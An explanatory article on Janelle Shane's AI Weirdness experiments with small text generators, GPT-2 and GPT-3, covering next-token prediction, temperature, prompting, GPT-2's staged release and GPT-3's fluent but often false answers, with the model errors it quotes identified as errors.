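# Janelle Shane's experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3 on AI Weirdness

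## The blog and the text generators it tested

AI Weirdness is a blog where Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, publishes text generated by language models and explains how they produced it. These programs learn from existing text to predict the next piece of text from what came before, and they write by making that prediction repeatedly. Shane began posting these experiments in 2016, using small models that ran on a laptop. She started using OpenAI's far larger GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in June 2020, generating recipes, fiction, lists and dialogue. Her posts from those years informally document how machine-written text became fluent and the false statements that came with that fluency.

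Shane has a PhD in electrical engineering and works on lasers in her day job, according to UC San Diego's *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017). She told the university, "I'm not a neural network researcher" and "My goal is humor." She was blogging before she wrote about AI, and her posts from May 2013 show gold in a cleanroom and a thermal image of a cup of tea. She changed subject when she saw a list of computer-generated recipes that called for shredded bourbon and chopped water, according to Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*. A typical post describes the data or opening text she supplied, lists results with jokes and a little explanation, and offers paying supporters another list. Readers also supply material. They helped collect 4,500 Halloween costumes in 2017 and more than 7,100 in 2018, when Shane worked with the New York Times on the project,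 according to AI Weirdness' *It’s neural net Halloween costume time*.

### Predicting the next piece of text

The OpenAI paper on GPT-2, by Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product. It is the probability of the first symbol, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

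p(text) = p(s1) × p(s2 | s1) × p(s3 | s1, s2) × …

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns high probabilities to the text in the training set. To write something new, the program computes a probability for every symbol that could come next, picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without checking at any step whether the text is true.

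Shane's early generators, char-rnn and textgenrnn, worked one character at a time and learned only from the examples she gave them, so they had to work out English spelling from those examples. Partway through training on a list of 4,500 costumes, char-rnn was producing "Sexy Purbie Lampire" and "Poth Rat" (AI Weirdness, 2017). Its spelling improved with more training, but nothing in the list could teach it that Statue of Liberty is a better idea than Statue of Pizza. Shane still uses char-rnn, which still has this limitation. In 2025 she trained it on an updated costume list that included characters from the film *Kpop Demon Hunters*. The completions of "Kpop" she published include "Kpop dumpster" and "Kpop Egg" (AI Weirdness, 2025). One reader had submitted the film's title with a hyphen, and char-rnn treats "K-Pop" and "Kpop" as unrelated strings.

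These programs could also use very little of the preceding text. The amount a model can use at once is called its context window. The cookie recipes Shane posted on AI Weirdness in March 2019 show the effect of a small window. She trained textgenrnn, whose window was about 40 characters, on roughly 1,000 recipes. A line such as "1 cup sugar" takes up eleven characters, so about three ingredients fit. The program couldn't take into account sugar listed further up, so it added sugar again and again.

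More training made textgenrnn's recipes worse. After three passes through the data, it produced a recognisable recipe. After six, there was less sugar and the recipe was more chaotic. After nine, the output was breaking down around the rows of plus signs that some cooks had used as decorative borders, even though the loss, which measures how closely the predictions match the training data, was the best it had been. Char-rnn, with a window of only 50 characters, managed the beginning, middle and end of a long recipe. Max Woolf, who wrote textgenrnn, then urged Shane to try it again, and this time it produced directions for "Butterstrange Bars" that a cook could almost follow. Shane noted that training has a random element, so a single bad run is weak evidence about a program, and said she was glad when researchers reported several runs together.

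### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Unlike these programs, GPT-2 had gone through pretraining, a first, broad round of training on a very large body of text. Radford and colleagues collected 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and at least a few other users had approved of. They left out Wikipedia because other researchers' test sets drew on it. GPT-2's symbols were tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and its context window held 1,024 of them, enough for a whole recipe with its directions.

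GPT-2 made it possible for the blog to feature longer forms of text. Shane had mostly kept to names and short phrases, and she had put off using more than 2,400 reader-supplied biographies of Dungeons & Dragons characters because she expected barely coherent results. She reported in *D&D character bios* (2019) that when she gave them to GPT-2, a character could keep the same name from start to finish.

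When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this to concern that people would use large models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI released the other versions over the next nine months.

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters, 2019 paper | Parameters, corrected | Public release |
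|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 124 million | February 2019 |
| Medium | 345 million | 355 million | May 2019 |
| Large | 762 million | 774 million | August 2019 |
| Full | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | November 2019 |

The two sets of figures describe the same models. OpenAI attributed the original counts to an error, but the old names remained in use. The "345-M" in Shane's posts is the medium version.

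By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it was gaining less and less time. OpenAI based the last step, releasing the full model, partly on a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the large model 6.72, a difference OpenAI judged small. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. It released the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

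GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2, and a context window of 2,048 tokens (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). OpenAI did not publish this model for download but kept it on its own servers. In June 2020, it let a limited group of testers send text to the model and receive the continuation. Shane was soon one of them.

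### From fine-tuning to prompts

That kind of access changed how Shane worked. She could fine-tune GPT-2, which means training the pretrained model further on a small, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's parameters so that it tends to produce text like the examples. Fine-tuning needed few resources. Woolf (2019), in *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2*, offered a free online notebook in which a default run took about 45 minutes, though the large version of GPT-2 was already too big for the memory of the server hardware Woolf had in mind.

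The alternative is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and write a prompt, which is text for the model to continue. A prompt can contain worked examples, an instruction or just an opening. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, stresses that this saves computation because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 only with prompts, typically containing 10 to 100 examples when the context window had room for them, whereas fine-tuning usually took thousands.

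Shane has used all of these methods to generate Halloween costumes, so their results are easy to compare. She trained char-rnn only on a list of costumes. In 2019 she fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same list, and it produced "incognito llama" and "gothy giraffe", which drew on its earlier training on web text as well as on the list. GPT-3 was too large for her to fine-tune, she explained on AI Weirdness (2020), so she gave it the opening of an article about popular costumes. It produced a dull imitation of such articles, with "Scary Scream Mask" among the year's favourites.

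Shane wrote an opening that could not have appeared in GPT-3's training text, which dated from 2019 or earlier. In it, she explained that a virus had ruled out costume parties, proposed costumes visible from a great distance, and claimed that a neural net had adapted a list of ideas for this purpose. The opening ended at the number 1 of that list, and GPT-3 continued with suggestions such as very large horns and "non-stop honking".

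The wording is roundabout because the GPT-3 of 2020 was, like GPT-2, a base model, meaning a pretrained model that only continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. An instruction may still work, because the web contains many instructions followed by their results, but the model is continuing a document either way. Shane therefore had to write the top of a page on which a list of strange costumes would plausibly come next.

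### Temperature

Shane ran into a problem with fine-tuning in the autumn of 2019, when she trained GPT-2 on themes from Inktober, an event in which artists make a drawing a day from a list of one-word themes. Only four years of official lists existed, and the medium-sized GPT-2 memorised them in seconds, which she compared in the AI Weirdness post *A.I.nktober* to "melting an M&M with a flamethrower". Reciting the lists solved the prediction task perfectly but produced no new themes. She got around this by raising the temperature, which she also calls creativity, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words.

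The model first gives each candidate for the next token a score, z. The program divides the scores by the temperature, T, before it turns them into probabilities:

p ∝ exp(z / T)

and then scales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1. Halving the temperature doubles every exponent, which amounts to squaring the probabilities: 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. After rescaling they are about 0.66, 0.24 and just over 0.10, and the favourite has pulled away. At T = 1.4 the same words would stand at about 0.45, 0.31 and 0.23.

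Shane generated Inktober themes at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.0 the model mostly repeated words from the list or filled the screen with dots. The higher settings brought in new words, but they also made the model less likely to predict a line break, which had been a very safe prediction in a list of single words. Without line breaks, the themes ran together into long chains such as "dust fleeting caveless few flee furious blasts". Shane concluded that when she had fewer than a few thousand examples, she was often better off writing a prompt.

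A low temperature reduces gibberish but doesn't necessarily make the text more accurate, because it favours the most likely word, which may not be the true one. If a model gives Sydney a higher probability than Canberra after "The capital of Australia is", lowering the temperature makes it answer Sydney more often. Shane described the underlying problem to the magazine Penumbric in October 2020, in *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, saying that the model is "rewarded for sounding right".

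### The posts as evidence

In early 2020, Shane told Neely-Cohen, who interviewed her for The Believer, that she posts perhaps one result in a hundred, in a deliberate order, and that she looks for the mistakes. In her 2020 costume post, she introduces the suggestions as favourites, and the first batch is numbered 1, 8, 5, 8, 7, 8, 12, so she probably picked them from several attempts. She also steers the models. She told Penumbric that the newer models' sentences tended to be boring, and that getting something interesting meant poking at the algorithm until it began "to act non-human again".

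Because the outputs in a post are selected, they can show that a model is capable of a certain mistake, but rarely how often it makes it. The selection includes successes as well as failures, since an unexpectedly apt costume idea suits the blog as well as one that makes no sense. A reader who took the published lists as typical output could therefore overrate GPT-3's wit as easily as underrate its grasp of the world.

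OpenAI also hand-picked the samples in its GPT-2 showcase, but it gave a rough success rate. The model produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics well represented in the training data, and it could do poorly on technical or esoteric ones. Shane seldom gives such a rate. Some of her posts do report the number of training examples or passes through the data, and name the settings she tried. Those posts are closer to experiments that somebody else could repeat, although most describe one person's session with one model.

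Two journalists at MIT Technology Review tried Shane's method, training textgenrnn on the plots of 360 Christmas films. They found it "pretty damn hard" to get anything funny out of the program, which suggests that a fair part of the humour on AI Weirdness is Shane's own work.

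## Recipes, stories and lists from GPT-2, 2019 to early 2020

### The smallest model

Shane tried GPT-2 in the week OpenAI announced it, when the public could download only the smallest version. In her February 2019 AI Weirdness post *GPT-2: It learned on the Internet*, she started a sentence about the black-capped chickadee, a small North American songbird, and let the model finish it. GPT-2 described the bird as native to Africa and "powerfully seductive". It also described a solar system with "only one sun, Pluto", and recommended watermelons for stability when describing carbon atoms.

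Shane still wrote that even this model, the worst of the four, was "leaps and bounds" more coherent than any network she had trained herself, because its sentences held together and often kept to a subject. The false statements are as fluent as the rest and contain no hedging. Most are too absurd to mislead anyone, but a reader who knew nothing about chickadees would have no reason to question the reference to Africa until the sentence mentioned seduction.

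She also noticed that GPT-2 responded more to a prompt's phrasing than to its content. When she began with "Behold, the three-toed sloth, known for its", the model continued with a grandiose list of body parts, little of it specific to sloths. Content still had some influence, since an opening about Darth Vader led GPT-2 to add Princess Leia and Jabba, whom Shane had not mentioned.

Shane prompted GPT-2 for a recipe with the title "Quitterbread bars", which came from a network she had trained on about 1,000 cookie recipes. GPT-2's ingredients included a medicated towel and 20 baking sheets. The directions gave a reasonable oven temperature, about 350°F, but then changed subject to crème brûlée and a painted cocktail costing $150. Shane didn't find this much more coherent than her own networks' recipes, and suspected that the other kinds of recipe in GPT-2's training data were making the output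 less coherent.

In the same post, Shane took OpenAI's worries about misuse seriously. She thought it might be hard to moderate a forum full of "angry time-wasting mostly-coherent bots", and pointed out that a government could already train a similar model, now that OpenAI had shown how well the technique worked. She didn't expect the small version to fool many people. Its advice on dangerous ingredients in microwaved food was to rinse them and cook them in a dishwasher. She also warned anyone who downloaded it that it had learned "some awful stuff from the Internet".

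In March 2019 she tested a possible defence in the AI Weirdness post *It takes a bot to know one*. Researchers at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Harvard had built a tool that uses GPT-2 to measure how predictable each word of a text is. GPT-2 predicts machine-written text better than human writing, so a very predictable text probably came from a machine. The tool worked on a sample from the full GPT-2, but film reviews from a Facebook model and near-gibberish from one of Shane's own networks scored much like human writing. She concluded that it would be useful against spam from GPT-2. She later lost faith in this kind of tool after a GPT-2 detector attributed an excerpt from her own book to a machine. In the AI Weirdness post *Apparently I am a robot*, she wrote that she had once suggested using the detector to catch cheating but had "completely changed" her mind.

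### Recipes

When Shane returned to recipes on AI Weirdness in January 2020, GPT-2 could produce a reasonable list of ingredients for a Black Forest cake, but its directions were less reliable. Some versions called for kneading the batter, and one suggested pouring it into a toaster. Shane thought the model could draw on the many cake recipes people had written, so she tried titles that nobody had written a recipe for. GPT-2's recipe for "Chocolate Chicken Chicken Cake" was an ordinary cake batter with no chocolate, plus one large chicken. The directions mix steps that suit a chicken with steps that suit a cake, so the cook bakes it until the chicken is done and then lets the cake cool.

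Shane then asked readers for the worst vintage American recipes they could find, especially ones with gelatin, and trained GPT-2 on them. Readers sent more than 800, according to the AI Weirdness post *AI + Vintage American cooking*, including a "Beef Fudge" made with marshmallow, chocolate chips and ground beef. She worried that she wouldn't be able to tell the model's recipes from the real ones, since a cook can put almost anything in jello. GPT-2's recipes included one without moose called "Fair and Moose".

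| Line of "Fair and Moose" | What is right about it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Three cans of crabmeat, drained, cut "in half quarters" | Has an amount, a can size and a preparation | Nobody cuts crabmeat into eighths |
| "1 1/2 green beans, chopped" | Has an amount and a preparation | The unit is missing, which leaves one and a half beans |
| A 10 3/4 oz can of condensed Cheddar cheese soup | The usual American can size | The directions never use it |
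| Green jello, drained | Belongs in a moulded salad | Packet jello is a dry powder |
| Steps 1 and 4: remove all internal rinds | Sounds like ordinary preparation | No ingredient has an internal rind |
| Step 2: prepare the crabmeat as the package directs | A stock phrase | Canned crab is already cooked |
| Step 3: chill in ice-cold water | Cooks do this to boiled vegetables | It would wash out the crab |
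| Step 5: prepare the cottage cheese as the package directs | The same stock phrase | Cottage cheese is ready to eat |
| Step 6: dissolve crushed ice in boiling water, stir with the cheese, pour into a mould, chill for four hours | Very nearly the way to make jello | Without the jello, nothing sets |
| Step 7: unmould, fill with "crab mixture", garnish with cucumber, chill | A normal finish for a moulded salad | There is no crab mixture, and nothing solid to unmould |

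The other eight ingredients, such as a tablespoon of grated onion, are unremarkable on their own. The directions use only five of the twelve ingredients and leave out the jello.

Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that ingredients go missing because the model's memory is terrible and because it doesn't know what is important. The second reason fits this recipe better. "Fair and Moose" is under 200 words, so it fits easily into GPT-2's context window, and the jello was still in that window when the model produced step 6. But the step doesn't connect the jello on the list with the reason for boiling water.

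GPT-2 did not consistently produce recipes that could pass as human-written at any setting. At low temperatures it repeated the same few recipes and left out a different key step or ingredient each time, while at higher temperatures it included golf balls and elk hide. Eel appeared often in the output although it was in the training data only once, and Shane could not find a reason for this.

A hobbyist got better results with beer. In *Our First AI Beer*, GPT-2 kept to one style and one variety of hop through a whole recipe, and the name "Big Stout" led to an imperial stout. The recipe format is mostly a list of ingredients to add, with weights and times, so a model can do fairly well by repeating the pattern. One line makes no sense, calling for a package of "Add 2.32 of Goodbelly".

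Shane concluded from her recipe experiments that AI was closer in brainpower to an earthworm than to a human, and that commercial AI was "not significantly smarter than this recipe AI". Her evidence for the second claim is thin, because she had trained this model on recipes that readers had chosen for being terrible. The model's failure to use the jello it had listed is better evidence of a weakness, since even the strangest of those recipes presumably used the gelatin they called for.

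### Fiction

Shane's earliest fiction prompts, in the February 2019 post, gave mixed results. In one, Harry Potter is waiting for Hermione while some icing hardens. GPT-2's continuation never returns to Harry or the icing. Instead, Hermione sips "bitter frost from her dinner", so the word "icing" seems to have led to ice. The Darth Vader prompt went better. Leia answers Vader's question about some festivities by mentioning Jabba's birthday cake. He then roars, "Did your father suffer there?", which is an odd question because he is her father. The model had learned which characters belong together but didn't reliably use their relationships.

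The full-size model could sustain a scene for longer. OpenAI sent Shane a sample in which Snape apologises to Hermione, and she published it on AI Weirdness that March. A snake appears and says "I forgive you". Several lines later, the scene returns to both the snakes and the forgiveness when another snake says "And I forgive you". But the speakers get mixed up when Harry says "It's not your fault" and then answers himself with "That's not what I meant to imply".

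The biographies in *D&D character bios* kept characters' names but often changed the facts about them. Phryk is a daughter in one clause and "he" in the next. In another biography, orcs capture and kill a warlock in the first sentence, but he is then in prison until adventurers rescue him. Other biographies became repetitive, including one that repeats the name Big Cat for most of a paragraph.

Games made these lapses easier to see, because a player could go back and check. *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming* (AI Weirdness, 2019) describes Shane's experience of playing GPT-2 Adventure in September 2019. A student named Nathan had made the game by training GPT-2 on classic text adventures such as Zork. Shane began floating in space, looked up and was in a maze, then walked north and met a troll beside a chasm. A room description included a sign reading "STOP! PAY TROLL!", but when she asked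 to read the sign, the game replied that it was "very simple". Two more attempts to read it failed, and the second left her in a gazebo.

The game also added whatever she mentioned to the story. If she asked a giraffe for directions, a giraffe appeared, and she could put it in her backpack. Typing the start of a cake recipe usually got her out of trouble, because it changed the kind of text likely to come next.

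AI Dungeon 2, which Nick Walton released that December, was a considerable improvement. Walton used the full GPT-2, trained it further on interactive stories written by people and added a penalty for repetition, according to Using Data's *Eat the moon*, which reprints parts of Shane's account. When Shane played, skeletons guarding a door opened it after she asked politely, and a band of orcs took her on as a drummer. As a dragon, she won the Great British Bake Off and then decided to return to her crag, so she was still a dragon later in the story. When she typed "Eat the moon", her character flew up and ate it.

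This tendency to go along with the player made the game funny but left the player few obstacles. Rock Paper Shotgun's *This AI text adventure generator lets you do anything you want* recommends starting commands with "attempt to", because the game otherwise skips straight to success. It also notes that the AI "forgets things and breaks a fair bit". In *This Roleplaying AI Makes a Great Dungeon Master*, Robitzki found that the game kept track of settings and characters far better than GPT-2 Adventure, although it named every character he met Dan.

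Some of the forgetting came from AI Dungeon's design. An ordinary adventure game stores the player's location and possessions separately from the text. *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, from 50 Years of Text Games, explains that AI Dungeon kept no such record and gave the model only recent text. Earlier details were lost unless somebody mentioned them again. Walton's company later expanded this text to the last eight exchanges and let players pin facts that the game would send to the model every time.

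More text would not have prevented every contradiction. The novelist Robin Sloan told the game to wait until civilisation had died and the earth was empty. In the next passage, his character walks through the wilderness and comes to a small village whose people seem happy and healthy.

### Lists

Lists need no plot, and GPT-2's training data contained many of them. In the February post, the smallest model tried to list ten favourite animals and numbered them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5. Shane was pleased that it could "almost remember" it was making a list. By May the lists were longer and better organised, as she showed in the AI Weirdness post *GPT-2: It can't resist a list*.

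One of these lists extends the traditional gold, silver and bronze medals. The fourth medal is iron, a sensible choice, followed by One Life, One Titan and One Death, then two sigils, and soon afterwards Desert Citron and City Pollen. Items 13 to 16 are all varieties of "Inorganic Light", including a metal plating and a metal spray ingredient.

Shane doesn't explain the drift in that post, but it follows from how a language model writes, because each item it adds becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. At item 4, the list contained three metals. By item 13, it contained nine more items, most of which sounded like objects from a fantasy game. One sigil makes another more likely, and the program never goes back to remove an item that isn't a medal.

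Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (2019) found a similar decline in imitations of Alexander Pope. GPT-2 wrote the first couplet of each poem in perfect style, then produced increasingly confused gibberish.

A list that drifts off topic can return to it, because the heading also stays in the text. Shane's list of cake ingredients goes from flour, salt and sugar to mushrooms and chillies, then to cinnamon and eggs, and later to hot sauce. Drift doesn't explain every mistake, though. In a list of favourite animals, maize is the second item, between giraffes and polar bears.

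The wedding anniversary list begins with the traditional gifts of paper, cotton and leather and continues to year 30, but it skips years 8, 26 and 28. Shane commented that GPT-2 was "not great at counting when the numbers get high". That may explain 26 and 28, but 8 isn't high, and the medals run from 1 to 18 without a gap. GPT-2 has no separate counter, so it predicts an item's number the same way it predicts the item. On the web, a plain "8." after item 7 is much more common than "8TH YEAR". Published anniversary lists also tend to go up in steps of five after year 15, so the training data probably contained many lists with missing years.

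### The same data, a larger model

When Shane wrote about cocktails that December, she thought GPT-2 had almost too much memory for the task, because its earlier output influenced later recipes. Once it had produced a strange recipe by accident, the next ones became stranger. One recipe in such a sequence begins by filling a microwave with ice.

The cocktails also allow a direct comparison with Shane's older programs. In the AI Weirdness post *Don't let an AI (even an advanced one) make you a cocktail* (2019), she recalls training textgenrnn and char-rnn on 1,000 cocktails a year earlier. One result, the Black Banana, lists crème de cacao four times, for a total of two and a half ounces. GPT-2 mostly listed each ingredient only once, although one of its drinks still had crème de cacao twice. But its drinks were no better: the "Big White Fizz" lists brandy and Tabasco but never adds them,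 and has the cook top up the glass with "crushed martini glass".

She repeated the exercise with the first lines of novels. In 2018 she had trained torch-rnn, another small network, on 10,096 of them, and it often invented words or lost control of the grammar. For AI Weirdness' *How to begin a novel* (2019), she trained the medium GPT-2 on the same lines. At a temperature of 0.7, its sentences were grammatical and had the rhythm of an opening, which she called "DRAMATICALLY better". Some were good enough to make her suspect copying, though she didn't think the model had plagiarised them. Memory alone can't explain the improvement, because GPT-2 had also learned English from millions of web pages before she trained it on the first lines.

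Shane found that GPT-2's better grammar let it write sentences that were terrible in a more human way, with awful similes and 19th-century bombast. She said that the tedious sentences were more typical than the ones she had picked out. The model also got stuck in loops, and her data had made this worse because somebody had submitted a title consisting of the word "sand" 2,000 times and she had forgotten to remove it. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced the repetition in theory, but it made the text wordy and hard to follow. She later published a few thousand unfiltered lines, so readers could judge the usual quality.

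The model's prose had improved much more than its accuracy about the physical world. In one opening the sun begins to set at the midday meal, and another reads "The moon had gone out." Shane attributed the effective lines to accident. She argued that GPT-2 had no particular gift for science fiction and was failing to predict what would fit among ordinary first lines. Readers of a novel will accept that the moon has gone out, but a similar claim in an article about the solar system would be false.

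## Questions of fact put to GPT-3, from summer 2020

GPT-2 had produced its false science while finishing sentences that Shane had started for fun. When she got access to GPT-3 in June 2020, she asked it for facts directly. She published the results on AI Weirdness on 17 June, in a post about whether the model could answer questions of any kind, and described the test as fairly unscientific.

### Horses, giraffes and lasers

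Each prompt was the letter Q, a question, and the letter A for GPT-3 to continue from, with no worked examples. Shane asked ten times how many legs a horse has. Two answers were simply correct and one was wrong ("Five. Count them yourself, but you better not touch 'em."). The other seven gave the right number and added something strange, such as "The other leg is attached to the ground."

GPT-3 did much worse when asked how many eyes a horse has, with one correct answer in ten. Most of the wrong answers gave the horse four eyes, such as two on the outside and two on the inside, and one gave it nine. Shane wondered whether a high temperature was making the model respond as if she wanted something weird, so she lowered it until the answers stopped changing. GPT-3 then repeatedly answered, "Four. Two in front, two in back."

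Ten trials per question give only a rough estimate of either rate. One correct answer in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45% (95% interval). The gap between the two questions is much better established. If the seven odd answers count as correct, GPT-3 got nine right on legs and one on eyes. If it were equally good at both questions, a gap that wide would occur only about once in 900 such pairs of tests. A likely reason for the gap is that people often write about four-legged animals but almost never state how many eyes a horse has, so "four" is the number associated with horses.

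The low-temperature result means that "four" was the model's most likely continuation rather than an unlucky draw. It doesn't show how much less likely "two" was, because a program that always picks the most likely word never outputs the second most likely. The ten earlier trials are better evidence of that, and "two" did badly in them.

Shane also asked GPT-3 for the number of giraffes in a typical living room, and it gave figures as low as 1.5 and as high as 43. When it did answer "none", it added that there were many individuals called Bertrand but no average person of that name. Asked to describe a horse, it once produced a sentence about cancelling the contract if a seller misdescribes the animal. Another time, it described a horse as five times the size of an elephant, up to six feet high, with a neck of seven to eight feet.

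Shane thought these questions might be unfair because few web pages answer them. She tried one that people do ask online, whether to use "through" or "threw", and GPT-3 answered correctly only some of the time. One of its wrong answers gave a made-up rule that depends on whether the thrower and the receiver are the same person, with examples about a burglar and a duchess.

Shane then asked how a laser works, a subject she knows from her day job. GPT-3 described a light beam that turns a gas into plasma and makes smoke explode, and it defined the beam's frequency as how many times per second it switches on and off. Shane called the answer grammatical, confident and "almost completely wrong". Lowering the temperature to 0.6 made the laser answers correct more often, though still unreliable, presumably because GPT-3's most likely text about lasers was closer to the truth. With the question about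 horses, a lower temperature made GPT-3 consistently repeat its mistake.

### Facts about whales

Shane suspected that GPT-3 was continuing her questions as if they were the start of a list of jokes. After answering the one about horses, it sometimes added more questions, including why the sky is blue ("Because blue is the only color the sun trusts"). In her next AI Weirdness post on the model, *Facts about whales*, she looked for a prompt that would produce only serious answers.

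Shane first prompted GPT-3 for jokes, giving it fake whale facts from a humorous Twitter account. It added more in the same informal, lower-case style, including that whales and leviathans are "secret friends". She then gave it eight true facts about whales and let it extend the list. She set the temperature to 0.9 and had GPT-3 generate ten continuations and keep the one it rated most probable. Shane marked four of the nine new statements true and five false.

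| GPT-3's statement | Shane's mark |
|---|---|
| All whales have two blowholes | False |
| Their skin pigment makes them easy to identify | False |
| Whales are very intelligent | True |
| One of the smallest whales is 3 feet long as an adult | False |
| A blue whale lives for 100 years | False |
| The oldest known whale is 211 years old | True |
| Whales eat 3,000 pounds of food a day | True, but only for some |
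| The two main types are toothed and baleen whales | True |
| Resting whales can hold their breath for up to 4 minutes | False |

Several of the false statements are close to true ones. Baleen whales do have two blowholes, while toothed whales have one. GPT-3 gave the length of the smallest whale as 3 feet, which Shane pointed out was one character away from the correct figure of 9 feet. Keeping the most probable of ten attempts won't reliably remove such a mistake, because the sentence reads just as well with a 3 as with a 9.

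GPT-3 did worse when the prompt imitated a popular web list promising ten amazing facts. It wrote that some dolphins live in the desert and that whales avoid the sea because it is too salty for them.

Shane next prompted GPT-3 with the opening of Wikipedia's article on whales. It continued with several paragraphs about humpbacks and orcas that she judged "basically 100% correct". When she searched for individual sentences, she found that most reproduced Wikipedia almost word for word. She wrote that a student who did this would fail for plagiarism. One sentence about orcas had apparently been in the article around 2008 and was no longer there, but she found it in 122 places online, including a piece of *Twilight* fan fiction. Such repetition makes a sentence easier for a language model to memorise. OpenAI had also included Wikipedia in GPT-3's training text, after leaving it out of GPT-2's.

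Shane wrote her own paragraph about whale evolution to get facts that GPT-3 couldn't copy. The model continued in the same factual tone but stated that most types of whale are no larger than an adult human and that the extinct Basilosaurus was longer than a blue whale. It also invented a group called "shovelnose" whales and assigned real species to it, with their Latin names.

This result is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding about jokes, because the Wikipedia prompt and Shane's own paragraph were both sober and informative, and the model continued both in the same manner. It was accurate when it could recite existing text but became unreliable when it had to compose its own. Shane published only one continuation of each, so the usual size of the difference is unknown.

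The last prompt opened a scene in which Darth Vader lectures a stormtrooper about blue whales. Vader's early remarks about the whales' size and far-carrying calls are broadly right. Then he says that blue whales live too deep for anybody to see, and that no human has ever seen one "and lived to tell the tale". This is false, since blue whales surface to breathe and tourists photograph them, but the line fits a menacing villain better than the truth would.

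### Sounding correct and being correct

Shane's explanation was that GPT-3 works in a world of text, where there is "no real difference between sounding correct and actually being correct". The claim that there are nine giraffes in the living room is worded nearly the same as the claim that there are none. People rarely mention that a room has no giraffes, so the false claim may even be closer to GPT-3's training text.

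This describes the training accurately. Training favours true statements only to the extent that people write them more often than false ones. A trained model may still be able to distinguish them, because doing so would help it predict what careful writers write. Much of the later argument about Shane's results concerns this difference between what the training rewards and what the model may have learned.

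Shane returned to the subject in a post on what she called "botsplaining". She wrote three statements that were technically true but condescending, for instance that humans have coexisted with dinosaurs because birds are dinosaurs, and used GPT-3 to add more. DaVinci, the largest version, was better at the tone than Ada, the smallest, but its facts were still mostly nonsense. Its additions included that a circle is technically a sandwich and that the Loch Ness Monster is "technically a giant Cuban cigar". Ada's output was less coherent and included the claim that the Earth "has only been round once before".

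One of DaVinci's additions begins with the correct explanation for the colours of flowers, that they attract pollinators, and attributes it to the reader's instinct. It continues with "but actually" and the claim that flowers bend light toward the colour pink. Shane's examples all corrected a common belief, so an addition that followed the pattern had to correct one too, and this one replaced a true belief.

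Gary Marcus, of the company Robust AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found something similar in short stories. Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* contains 157 tests from August 2020, which Douglas Summers-Stay ran for them because OpenAI had refused them access. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis wrote that it seemed to assume grape juice was poisonous. The story's shape may matter more than the juice, since a character who can't smell a drink usually comes to harm from it, and when the glass held bleach, GPT-3 sensibly sent the drinker to hospital.

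The collection contains 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the tests to be difficult and had dropped any that AI Dungeon handled reasonably. AI Dungeon by then ran on a version of GPT-3.

### The dispute over prompts

Other people with early access thought that such tests measured the prompt more than the model. Arram Sabeti argued in arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020) that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The writer Gwern Branwen similarly argued in *GPT 3* that users write prompts to teach the model what they want, rather than programming it in the normal way.

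Sabeti's argument is most useful as advice to ask similar questions in different ways. Taken literally, it would make every failure uninformative, because nobody can try every prompt. Kevin Lacker came close to following that advice with Shane's questions. Each session in his *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) opened with a default prompt that OpenAI suggested, made up of five factual questions and their answers. GPT-3 then answered that a giraffe has two eyes, a spider has eight eyes and a frog has four legs. Lacker didn't ask about horses, but a model that could give the right number of eyes for a giraffe probably had the information it needed for a horse, even though Shane's bare question had failed to bring it out.

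With the same prompt, GPT-3 gave confident but false answers when the questions stopped making sense. It answered that the sun has one eye, that a foot has two eyes, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It also named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. Lacker found the wrong answers about presidents fascinating because each person named had held power over something connected with America at about the right date. All five examples in the prompt had definite answers, so none showed the model how to decline a question.

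Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, supplied that missing example. He added an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real". He also added two nonsense questions with that response. Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes this method and tests it more widely, with more examples and the temperature set to zero. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing only one, about the volume of a square, which people might miss too. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Five of the seven it rejected had no knowable answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

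This is strong evidence that GPT-3 could detect at least some nonsense. But some of the mistakes suggest that it was partly relying on wording. It first rejected a question about how a hard drive works, and Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible ones fixed the problem, and the question was counted as a success. He then rewrote the nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight rewrites, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", and these are not in the 36.

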